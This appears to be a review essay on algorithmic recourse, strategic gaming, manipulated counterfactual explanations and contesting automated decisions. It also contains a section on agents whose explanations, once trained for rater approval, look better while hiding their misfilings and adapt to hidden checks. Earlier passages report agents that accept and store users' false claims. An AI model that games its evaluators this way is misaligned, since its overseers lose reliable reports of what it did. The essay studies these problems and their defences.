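Advice can also expire when the model stays the same. Suppose rising rent adds half a point a month to Omar's utilisation. If he pays off 25 points' worth of debt over a year, he ends up at 31% and the lender rejects him. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by holding the model fixed and letting people's circumstances follow trends. In its simulations, even methods built to be robust failed more often as the trend grew stronger. The paper's own method bases its advice on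 the date when the person will reapply, but it needs a reasonable forecast of their circumstances on that date.

When the number of places is fixed, an applicant's success also depends on how well others do. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two places and four applicants. The cut-off score is 0.51, so the two rejected applicants raise their scores to about 0.51 and apply again. Two newcomers also apply, one of them with a higher score, so only one of the returning applicants gets in.

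Some failures are unavoidable when places are limited. If there are places for 40% of applicants, at most two-thirds of the rejected 60% could get in, and only by displacing everyone accepted before. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found that advising people to reach the old cut-off made them work harder but barely raised their acceptance rate. The paper's alternative sets higher targets and advises some people not to try. In one synthetic population, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised average effort by half but acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Selecting whom to advise can spare people pointless work, but it leaves some out. On census data, the method gave advice to 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women.

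Ceccon and colleagues want advice to stay valid for a stated period, so that applicants can take their time. They built a simulation in which new people apply at every step, a fixed number are accepted, and the cut-off adjusts. Rejected applicants may give up, especially after repeated failures or when the advice demands a lot. Those who stay may make only some of the changes, and may wait before reapplying. Two programs learn by trial and error in the simulation. One picks a target score for rejected applicants, and the other picks the changes each applicant needs to reach it, favouring features that have proved easier to change.

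Reliability is the share of people accepted among those who carried out the advice and reapplied. Feasibility is the share of recently rejected people who carried out the advice and reapplied. Aiming at the latest cut-off gave a reliability of about 40%. The learned method could reach 95%, and at any given reliability it was more feasible than adding a fixed safety margin. But when reliability was held at 95%, feasibility fell as the promised period grew from one step to five, because people had to do more to meet the requirements of longer-lasting advice and fewer could manage it.

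The advice succeeded at a high average rate in a simulation, but the paper overstates this result by describing the advice as guaranteed for the period. There is also no proof that the learning method will find such advice. Early applicants to a real system would receive poor advice while the programs were still learning.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, study where such a competition ends. In their game, an institution ranks everyone by a weighted score and accepts a fixed fraction. It derives the weights from the average profile of the people it accepts, so those people set both the standard and the direction in which others must improve. Rejected candidates then decide how much effort to make, the institution recalculates, and the next round begins. Under the model's simplest version of effort, a candidate twice as far from the cut-off needs four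 times the effort.

The game can settle in two ways. In one, the score depends only on features that nobody can change, so effort is useless. In the other, effort would still raise a candidate's score but is no longer worthwhile. One example has university applicants whose grades are fixed but who can retake the GRE, an admissions test with a maximum score of 340. Rejected applicants improve quickly for about 20 rounds, then slow down as they approach the maximum. This is a worked example, not evidence about real admissions. The institution in the model never checks whether the people it accepts do well. An institution that did check might stop rewarding test scores once everyone had inflated them.

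### Corrections to an agent

Dana's expense agent can also lose her corrections between sessions. In March she tells it that client dinners count as entertainment, and it refiles the claim. In April she starts a new session, and it files the next client dinner as a travel meal. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes this as the usual experience, with people fixing the same mistake at the start of every conversation. Existing memory systems for agents store facts, such as a user's preferences, but not how to carry out a task.

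Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system converts a correction into an explicit rule and inserts it when the agent makes the relevant decision. On 71 test scenarios, agents complied with what they should have learned 95% of the time, compared with 55% when the system only retrieved stored material. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also built the test, so the figures may be lower on other people's tasks. But the comparison suggests that saving a correction isn't enough, and that the agent also needs to see it when making the decision it applies to.

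Even a 95% chance of categorizing each client dinner correctly may not be enough for Dana, who wanted to be at least 85% sure that the agent would put none in the wrong category next month. If each result is independent of the others, the chance of getting them all right is 86% for three dinners but only 81% for four.

An agent's memory can also keep claims that should have been removed. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests personal agents that go along with a user's claim, save it in their notes and rely on it in later chats. Correcting the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two turns of editing the notes reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. One strong instruction when the claim was saved worked as well as the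 two turns of editing. For Dana, an agent's apology in the chat is therefore weak evidence that its notes have changed, and she should check them herself.

A correction can also be lost within a single task. *KEEPER* (2026) traces an agent that rewrites its notes as it works. The notes placed it in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen, and described an empty pot as containing an unknown substance. After a new observation, the agent corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. Later the location became wrong again. The claim about the pot survived several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without the agent ever correcting it. This is one case, and the corrections came from the agent's surroundings instead of a user, but it shows why checking only once, right after a correction, can mislead.

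A model upgrade affects Dana's correction differently depending on where she made it. A rule in the agent's notes will remain, but the new model may interpret it differently, for instance by not applying it to dinner with a prospective client. The developer could check for such changes by adapting the test that Rawal and colleagues used on loan advice. It could keep a set of claims that users had corrected, run the old and new models on them with the same stored rules, and count the corrections that no longer hold. It could also consider that count when choosing among candidate models, much as Ganesh and colleagues suggest for lenders.

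Dana's finance team could also enforce the rule outside the model by making the claim form reject any travel meal that lists a client as a guest. This would work whichever model filled in the form, as long as the agent still listed the client.

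## Strategic gaming by applicants, explanation providers and models

Omar's lender advised him to cut his card utilisation from 50% to 25%. If he owes $5,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, he can do this by paying off $2,500 or by opening a second card with the same limit and not using it. The model accepts him either way, but opening the second card doesn't reduce his debt or make him more likely to repay a loan.

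### What counts as gaming

Strategic classification is the study of how an institution should make decisions when people adapt to its rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school admitted students on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

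In their model, the institution publishes its rule first. Applicants then change their records if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The institution wants each decision to match what the applicant's original record deserved, so it has to allow for the changes in advance. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and a place is worth slightly more to any parent than the price of 100 books. The school should require 200. A family with 100 books will buy another 100, but a family with 99 won't buy 101, so the school gets exactly the children it wanted. However, admitted families that started with fewer than 200 books have to buy books just to qualify.

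Hardt and colleagues also tested the approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumptions about how hard gaming would be were partly wrong.

In the model, every change counts as manipulation, since nothing an applicant does can alter what she deserved. That assumption suits spammers, but Omar might really pay off his debt. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses cause and effect to separate improvement from gaming. Y is what the institution wants to know, such as whether Omar would repay, and Ŷ is its prediction. A person improves if her response to the rule raises Y, and games the rule if her response changes Ŷ but not Y.

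This definition doesn't depend on motive. Someone who follows a lender's advice in good faith may be gaming its model, and someone who takes a degree only to impress employers still improves if the degree teaches her to program. Under this definition, a skilled programmer also games the model by publishing code she had kept private, because her predicted skill rises while her actual skill stays the same. This is awkward because the model's prediction is now more accurate.

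### Advice that leads to improvement

Ordinary recourse can recommend gaming because it asks only whether the model will accept the new record. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough might get in by taking cough drops, which ease the symptom and do nothing about the infection. Their method would recommend vaccination. It solves this problem:

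minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means the person is actually qualified after taking action a, and γ is the minimum probability of Y = 1 that a recommendation must achieve. Causal recourse has the same form, except that its constraint is on the model's decision. Because this method's constraint is on Y, it recommends changing only causes of Y, since any other change would take effort without making the person more likely to be qualified.

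One of their tests uses a partly synthetic model of hiring. A degree makes someone a better programmer, and better programmers are more active on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. An applicant can look more active without learning anything by having software generate daily commits (saved changes to code). Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only that rejected applicants work on their GitHub profiles, and almost none of these applicants became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

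Improvement should also lead to acceptance. If the model predicts accurately for people who have acted on the advice, their chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the score needed for approval. If t is 50%, this minimum is 90% when γ is 95%, and 50% when γ is 75%. When König and colleagues fitted new models to the same data, the new models accepted nearly as many of the people who had improved as the original models did, but were unlikely to accept people who had followed the other methods' advice.

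Improvement takes the applicant more time and effort than gaming, though. A degree takes years, and someone who needs a job now may prefer to add commits. König and colleagues argue that an employer who promises to honour such advice commits itself to misjudging people, while one who makes no promise may let applicants waste their effort. They accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

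The method also does little to help the programmer with private code. The employer can't see that she is already qualified, so it may advise her to get a degree she doesn't need. Like causal recourse, the method requires knowing at least which variables affect which, and institutions rarely know this.

### Advice that undermines itself

If many applicants who are advised to increase their GitHub activity do so by automating commits, that activity stops being a sign of skill. A retrained model will then no longer count it, and will reject the people who followed the advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Rawal and colleagues had studied model updates caused by new or corrected data, but here people following the advice cause the update that makes it stop working.

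A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if:

L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x) for every record x in the group

L̂ is the original model's decision, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection. L̂ᵐ is the decision of the best possible model retrained on a mix of the original applicants and people who have acted on advice. Retraining must never turn an acceptance into a rejection, whatever the proportions of the mix.

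König and colleagues prove that a method is valid if, once the institution has seen an applicant's new record, knowing what she did in response to advice tells it nothing more about whether she is qualified. Automated commits fail this condition. An employer who admires a busy GitHub account would think less of it on learning that its own advice had prompted the activity. If no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, the condition can fail in only two ways:

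- The advice changes an effect of the target, such as GitHub activity.
- The decision or the advice depends on an effect of the target, even if the advice is to change a cause.

Advice to change an effect of the target undermines itself, because the effect is evidence of the target only while the target produces it. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatric facility decides which patients may spend a day outside. It predicts their risk of self-harm from a general risk score and a quick examination of their mood that day. If the facility advises refused patients to answer the examination questions differently, their answers become weaker evidence of their risk. The retrained model then relies on the general score and again refuses everyone whose score is unfavourable, even though they followed the advice. A degree remains evidence that someone can program even when people earn it on advice,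 because earning it teaches them to program.

A numerical example illustrates the other kind of failure. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, and applicants' autonomy, which the employer can't observe, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45 with a degree or above 0.55 without one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without one are active only if they are qualified.

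The model accepts degree holders, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If these rejected applicants then get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of degree holders who are qualified drops to 43%. A new model trained on this data rejects every degree holder, including those who had degrees from the start.

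This example shows that advising people to change a cause isn't always enough. But the degree was poor advice anyway, because it would qualify only 18% of the people who take it. Improvement-focused recourse that used each applicant's own record wouldn't recommend it at any reasonable level of confidence. König and colleagues also say that advice about causes stays valid if the unmeasured influences change at random before the person reapplies, or if they combine with the measured ones in certain simple ways, such as by addition.

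The researchers tested the theory on five kinds of artificial data and in a college setting, where the model predicted first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the target. After applicants had followed the advice, the researchers refitted the model and compared acceptance rates. In the college setting, the rate fell by nearly 80% for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. The rate did not change in any setting for improvement-focused recourse.

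The researchers made effects easier to change than causes so that the methods would give different advice. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore recommended changing the effect. The 80% measures the damage when gaming is the easiest option, not how often it is the easiest. Automating commits is clearly easier than earning a degree, but for many features nobody has checked whether gaming is easier than real improvement.

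### Training the model to expect the advice

König and colleagues leave the method of training alone and change the advice. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, work on the model too. Their version of recourse recommends the action a that solves:

maximise (predicted score after a) − c(a)/κ

The cost of the action is c(a), and a higher κ makes people respond more strongly. Since the formula contains only the predicted score, it will recommend gaming whenever the model gives higher scores for it. The lender has to protect against this through its choice of model. It calculates how people would respond to its current model, including any change in their real creditworthiness, and refits the model to the result. It repeats this until refitting no longer changes the model.

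At that point, following the advice no longer changes the criteria applicants must meet. König and colleagues note that a model that is stable in this sense also satisfies their definition of performative validity.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that the process settles if people respond weakly enough. They estimate that the proof covers only values of κ below about 0.00000001, but in practice the process settled at much higher values. On data about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, it settled within a few rounds at every value they tried. On partly synthetic loan data, it failed to settle when κ was 5, 10 or 15. The stable models predicted better than a model trained without regard to people's responses, and their advantage grew with κ.

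These results provide little evidence about real borrowers. For the Taiwanese clients, the researchers used another model's scores as the outcome, and they estimated the effects of each action from a causal graph they assumed was correct. They report prediction errors and where people direct their effort, but not how many people become better at repaying. Still, the approach suits a lender that controls its own model. An adviser who does not control the model can only recommend changes that would improve the applicant's ability to repay, as König and colleagues do.

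### Explanations that suit the provider

The lender can game explanations too, since it decides which one Omar sees. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh objected that whoever chooses among the possible counterfactuals can pick a convenient one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows how wide the choice is by comparing several standard methods on one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the entry for a bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching methods, a provider could get any feature it liked into the explanation. It could also adjust a method's settings or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it produced a suitable explanation, and all of these explanations would be technically correct.

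A provider such as a bank may do this to hide discrimination, or to give people it doesn't want as customers advice they can't follow. The motive may also be commercial. For example, a job applicant could see an advertisement for a Python course beside an explanation that she would have got an interview if she knew Python. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations are so ambiguous that a provider can devise ones nobody can contest, even without attacking a particular explanation method.

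A dishonest provider can also design its model to manipulate the explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that look fair to an auditor but let the provider give one group advice that is much easier to follow. They exploited the way many methods search for a counterfactual. These methods start at the applicant's record and move in small steps, each in the direction that looks best locally, so the starting point can determine which counterfactual they find.

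They trained the model so that searches starting from real records ended far from those records for everyone, while searches starting from slightly altered records ended close by. In their example, the lender changes a man's age by half a year before running the search and gets advice that asks him to make much smaller changes. The auditor uses the real records and sees men and women getting similar advice.

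The largest effect was in a model that predicts violent crime in US communities. The average cost of recourse was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an audit would have found almost no difference. With the secret alteration, the cost for the others fell to 1.8. The model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. With three other search methods, the alteration reduced the cost of recourse by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On German credit data, it roughly halved the cost with all four methods.

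Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly disturbed record cut the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, but the model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features helped with little loss of accuracy. Smaller models were also harder to manipulate, but one with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate.

The researchers tested the attack only on neural networks and assumed that the lender knows which method the auditor will use. The attack also depends on a search that can settle on an action that is not the easiest. Ustun and colleagues' method for linear models finds the easiest action and proves that no other is easier, so the attack would not work against it.

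A provider is harder to catch if it leaves the model unchanged and only selects which explanations to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In the paper's example, a bank claims to prefer explanations that change few features. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man, although that explanation changes only one feature.

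They simulated a provider that avoids mentioning sex, relationship or marital status while claiming only to minimise the number of features changed. An auditor with the provider's full code would have found nothing wrong after checking ten cases, but eight problems after checking 100. An auditor without full details of the procedure has to look for explanations that seem suspiciously poor. This doesn't work either, because in 25 of 100 comparisons the censored explanations changed fewer features on average than the uncensored ones.

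Even an auditor who can reproduce every explanation can't tell what else the provider tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance. Before generating any explanations, a provider would declare the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the chance steps in a method. Industries such as banking would also agree on common standards.

Cryptography can enforce part of this. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the lender first publishes a code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the lender sends a proof that it used those weights and followed the agreed method. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the model. She also supplies part of the random input, which stops the lender from rerunning the method until it gets a result it likes. In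 tests, a proof took at most 90 seconds to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

A valid proof doesn't show that the model is fair, and someone still has to choose a good method. The system covers explanations that list the features that mattered most, so it would need further work to cover recourse advice. It also wouldn't easily stop the trick with the altered ages, because the applicants whose proofs failed would be the ones getting advice that was easy to act on.

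### Models that learn to explain themselves well

Developers can create a similar problem without anyone trying to deceive. If training rewards explanations for looking good, they can come to look better without the model's behaviour improving.

Suppose Dana's agent misfiles 10 of every 100 claims, and the developer pays people to rate its explanations. At first the explanations are plain ("restaurant receipt, dated during a trip"), and the raters spot eight of the 10 mistakes. The developer then trains the agent to get higher ratings. Its explanations now refer to "the closest match under company policy", and the raters spot only two. The ratings have gone up, but the agent still misfiles 10 claims, and Dana will find it harder to learn why.

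The comparison with GitHub commits works up to a point. An explanation is evidence about an agent's behaviour only if the behaviour, or whatever caused it, also shapes the explanation. Directly rewarding the explanation weakens that connection, much as advising applicants to add commits weakens the connection between commits and skill. The causal definition of gaming also applies to models because it doesn't depend on motive. An applicant who automates her commits knows what she is doing, but training reinforces whatever raised the rating, so a developer who finds no sign of deceit can't conclude that the explanations are sound.

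Gaming is harder to correct in the agent's case than in hiring. Employers eventually find out whether the people they hired can program, and a model retrained on that information learns to ignore GitHub activity. A developer whose raters see only explanations gets no such correction. More training on the same ratings will push the explanations further in the same direction, and the ratings won't reveal the problem, so someone has to compare the explanations' claims with the receipts.

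The developer does have some advantages over an employer. It can run the agent on the same claim repeatedly, and it can test an explanation by removing the cause it names and running the agent again. It also decides what training rewards. The equivalent of improvement-focused recourse would be to reward the agent for filing claims correctly and leave ratings of its explanations out of training. The explanations might then be less polished, but the agent would have less incentive to make them misleading.

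That solution requires someone who can tell whether the agent filed a claim correctly. That is easy to judge for a restaurant receipt and much harder for a long task that nobody has time to check. Overseers of such tasks rely most on explanations, so they would be harmed most if training has rewarded the agent for explanations that look good.

### Keeping the rules secret

Hardt and colleagues note that institutions often justify secrecy as a way to prevent gaming, especially in credit scoring. If Omar doesn't know that utilisation matters, he has no reason to open a second card. But they call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. They allow that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

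Keeping a check secret is likely to work less well on a model than on an applicant. Omar sees the results of only a few applications. An agent in training may make thousands of attempts and get a score for each, so training can adapt it to a hidden check even if nobody describes the check to it. To keep a check useful, the developer has to keep its results out of training as well.

Secrecy can seriously harm people who need to correct errors. Suppose a lender rejects Omar because its records wrongly show that he defaulted on a loan he never had. If the lender won't tell him what counted against him, he may spend a year paying down his credit card, only to be rejected again. Secrecy makes the model harder to game, but it may also leave Omar with no way to find the mistake.

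It also makes gaming by the provider easier. Yadav and colleagues point out that a lender that keeps its model confidential can make decisions with one model and explain them with another. Hinns and colleagues conclude that people who have only the explanations can almost never detect cherry-picking in practice, even if they pool their explanations.

Lenders could keep fewer things secret. They risk little by publishing factors that people can change only by becoming better borrowers. For factors that people can game, the lender could show each applicant the information it holds about her and which items counted against her, but keep the exact weights and cut-offs secret. Omar would then discover the false default. He would also learn that utilisation matters and might think of the second card, so the lender would accept some gaming in exchange for fewer uncorrected errors.

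Dana's finance team has an easier choice because it can explain fully how the agent filed her claim while keeping secret which claims it will check against the receipts. The explanation gives Dana everything she needs to correct her claim. If the team picks the claims to check at random and keeps the results out of training, the agent can't learn to behave well only when someone is checking.

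## Showing that a decision was wrong and getting it reversed

Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and get it reversed. Omar would need it if his lender rejected him because its records show a default on a loan he never had. Advice about his card utilisation wouldn't correct that mistake.

Someone who contests a decision presumes that the system erred and tries to get the decision reversed, whereas someone seeking recourse accepts it and tries to get a different one next time. They need different information. Advice on recourse is useful only if it names things the person can change, while someone contesting a loan decision often wants to know whether it depended on things she can't change, such as her age or race, because the lender may have no right to use them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude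 that no single counterfactual explanation can serve both purposes.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from what the decision maker wants. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. They define three decisions about a person i:

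- **Normatively correct:** d\*(i) = y, where y is 1 if she would in fact repay and 0 if she wouldn't.
- **Epistemically correct:** d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with record x would repay, and τ is the lender's threshold, which sets how much risk of error it accepts.
- **Actual:** d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the record the lender holds, which may contain mistakes.

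A "normatively" correct decision is one that serves the lender's own aim, whether or not it is morally right. Suppose the lender's approval threshold is an 80% chance of repayment. Among people with Omar's true record, 85% repay, but the model puts his chance at 70%, so the lender rejects him. The epistemically correct decision was to approve him. But if he would have lost his job and defaulted, the rejection was normatively correct by luck.

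Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person | Evidence the model never used |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true record warrants a different decision | Wrong entries, or equally good models that disagree |
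| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar record | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar record | LIME results that conflict with a sound intuition |

If the lender's record of Omar is accurate, a wrong decision about him implies that the model gave his record a wrong probability. But even a flawless model can reject him if someone entered a default that never happened.

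Judging lenders by their own aims is useful because people settle most such disputes by negotiation, and a lender can't easily dismiss an argument that rests on its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but deliberately leave those grounds out. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's 65-year-old applicant, for example, might have a fair complaint about the use of age even if the model estimated the chance of repayment perfectly.

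### Explanations that reveal an error nearby

Many researchers have expected ordinary explanations to help people challenge decisions. The explanation would show how the model behaves, and the person would notice that the behaviour makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three versions of this idea, assuming in each case that the person's intuition is correct.

Suppose Omar learns from a counterfactual explanation that he would have got the loan with $100 more income. Some sharp cutoffs are justified, such as the one between applicants aged 17 and 18. If this one isn't, Omar and an otherwise identical applicant who earns $100 more should get the same decision, so the lender is wrong about one of them. But Omar can't tell whether it should have approved both or rejected both.

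The LIME method makes many slight changes to a record, measures how the model's estimate changes, and fits a straight-line approximation to the results. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raises Omar's estimated chance of repaying. That is backwards, so if the line fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates near his record are wrong. But the decision to reject him may still be right. If the model gives him a 65% chance of repaying and his true chance is 60%, a lender with a threshold of 80% should reject him either way.

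Anchors are simple conditions that almost always produce the same decision near a given record. Suppose the model rejects 95% of nearby records with utilisation above 45%, while Omar believes that ten years without a missed payment is reason enough to approve anyone. If he is right, and more than 5% of all nearby records meet both conditions, the model must be wrongly rejecting some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues count this too as proof only of an error near Omar's record, not of one in his own case. But if his rule really is sufficient and he meets it himself, that would seem to show his rejection was wrong without any anchor. Such rules are rare, though, because other factors can usually override them, as when heavy debt outweighs even a very high salary.

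Most models make errors somewhere, so an error on a similar case is a poor reason to reverse a decision, though it may be a good reason to review it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and they require only the first for contestability. By that standard, Omar can reasonably complain about the loan-size effect, but the complaint alone shouldn't get him the loan.

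### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversal. One comes from the Rashomon set of equally accurate models. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 35 of them approve Omar. If approval is correct, 65% of the models are wrong about him. If rejection is correct, 35% are. A model drawn at random from the set therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him:

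P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share approving, share rejecting)

The result assumes that the applicant's record is accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell each applicant how much the models disagree, and to sample the models at random without looking at the applicant's record. Otherwise a lender could pick models that agree with its decision.

This evidence doesn't always oblige the lender to reverse its decision. The bound can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a decision was probably wrong. It is also 10% whether 90 of the models approve Omar or 90 reject him. He has a much stronger complaint if 90 approve him, because the lender then happened to deploy one of the few that reject him. Applicants therefore need to see how many models approve them and how many reject them. If most of the models approve Omar and the lender has no reason to think its own model is better, it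 should reverse the decision.

When the models' vote is close, the lender's next step should depend on why they disagree. If every model's estimate of Omar's chance of repaying is near the threshold, the lender has little to lose by approving him. If some estimates are 40% and others are 95%, the lender doesn't know enough about him and should find out more before deciding again.

### Wrong entries in the record

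Omar has a stronger case because the default on his record is false. If he can prove that he never had the loan, and the model approves the corrected record, a proof by Freiesleben and colleagues implies that the rejection was epistemically incorrect, assuming that the model itself is correct. The lender could dispute that assumption only by questioning the model it used to reject him.

It would be wrong for the lender to keep the rejection in that case, but it can take reasonable precautions.

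The lender should check the rest of the record before reversing its decision, because applicants have no reason to report mistakes that help them. If the corrected record still falls below the threshold, the lender should fix the entry but can keep its decision.

Finding the mistake is often harder than proving it. Applicants usually know only what they entered themselves, and a lender may have added a court judgment against someone else with the same name. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system lists her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it named the ratio she needed, since she could then calculate that hers is already lower. Showing her the record takes less work and is more reliable.

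### Evidence the model never used

A student accused of cheating can show her professor early drafts and a version history, and the professor can take them into account. A model with a fixed list of inputs can't. Suppose Omar's utilisation is high only because he paid for a work trip, and his employer has confirmed in writing that it will reimburse him next week. The lender's model has no field for that letter. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if it changes the correct decision:

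d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e)

X is the set of features the lender used, and E is the set of additional features. The argument relies on the principle that beliefs should be based on all the available evidence. There is also a proof that a lender who makes the best possible use of X and E will, on average, make no more normatively incorrect decisions than one who makes the best possible use of X alone. Some mistakes remain even then, because nobody can foresee, for example, that an applicant will win the lottery and repay.

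The proof supports a duty to consider new evidence more strongly than a duty to reverse the decision. It assumes that the lender knows how the evidence changes the odds of repayment, but a lender probably has no data on reimbursement letters. Rejected applicants also choose what to send, so Omar will send the letter but may leave out a redundancy notice. A loan officer who trusts every submission could therefore make more mistakes than the model.

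Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that lenders can rarely calculate the effect of new evidence, and they expect lenders and applicants to negotiate. They think lenders have the most reason to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain. If the lender can confirm Omar's letter with a phone call and would approve him at the lower utilisation, it would struggle to defend a refusal.

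Showing that a decision was wrong and getting it reversed is easier if both sides want an accurate decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues assume for most of their argument. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial, because an institution that admits a mistake may lose trust or face liability.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote also find single counterfactuals a weak basis for contesting a decision, partly because the institution chooses which one to give. In their example, a rejected job applicant named Kenji learns that he would have been hired with one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he can contest the decision on the second ground even if race was not the main reason for it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy of giving people the main reason might therefore leave Kenji without the fact he needs to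 contest the decision.

Institutions can't easily list every counterfactual that might matter. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, even if changing both would get her an interview. Checking every combination takes 7 tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own queries to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. They discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, and reports from his past jobs showed that it hadn't affected his work. A case worker could have suggested asking about the test, which he might not have thought to do. He could then have used the reports to argue that the test was irrelevant.

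Suppose Omar gets five queries. If he removes the default and the model approves him, he knows the default decided his case. If he changes only his age and the answer changes, he has evidence that the model uses age directly. If changing his postcode changes the answer, the postcode might be a stand-in for race, but he would still have to show that it works as one. He can't use queries to find out whether other models disagree or how much the reimbursement letter should count. Even if the five answers reveal nothing, the lender could still be at fault.

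A query can also expose a bad reason for a correct prediction. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that rates Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue but wouldn't if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. Huang and Grote take this as grounds for contesting the prediction. Yet thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so Yaojun may be at high risk for a reason the model didn't use. The query justifies a review, but the reviewer may well keep the prediction.

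Omar could learn from the same five queries that opening an unused second card would get him the loan. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge, which could deepen inequality. People could also combine the answers they receive to reconstruct the model or infer private information. If Omar's lender returned exact scores, three well-chosen queries would reveal its whole two-feature formula. Huang and Grote accept limiting queries to protect privacy, although this lowers the chance of finding an error.

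The lender could reduce the risk further by setting different limits for different kinds of query. Omar learns little about gaming the system by asking what would happen if a disputed default were removed, because he still has to prove that the default is false. He also can't exploit anything he learns from changing his age. The lender could allow such queries freely, ration those about credit cards, and answer only "approved" or "rejected". This would let people test a limited set of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues also want, mainly so that people can see whether a corrected record would change the decision.

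### What European law provides

Two EU laws matter most here, the GDPR and the AI Act.

| Provision | What it provides | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express one's view, and a right to contest | Applies, with amendments proposed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies from 2 August 2026, but depends on postponed rules |
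| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person affected has the right to contest it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring.

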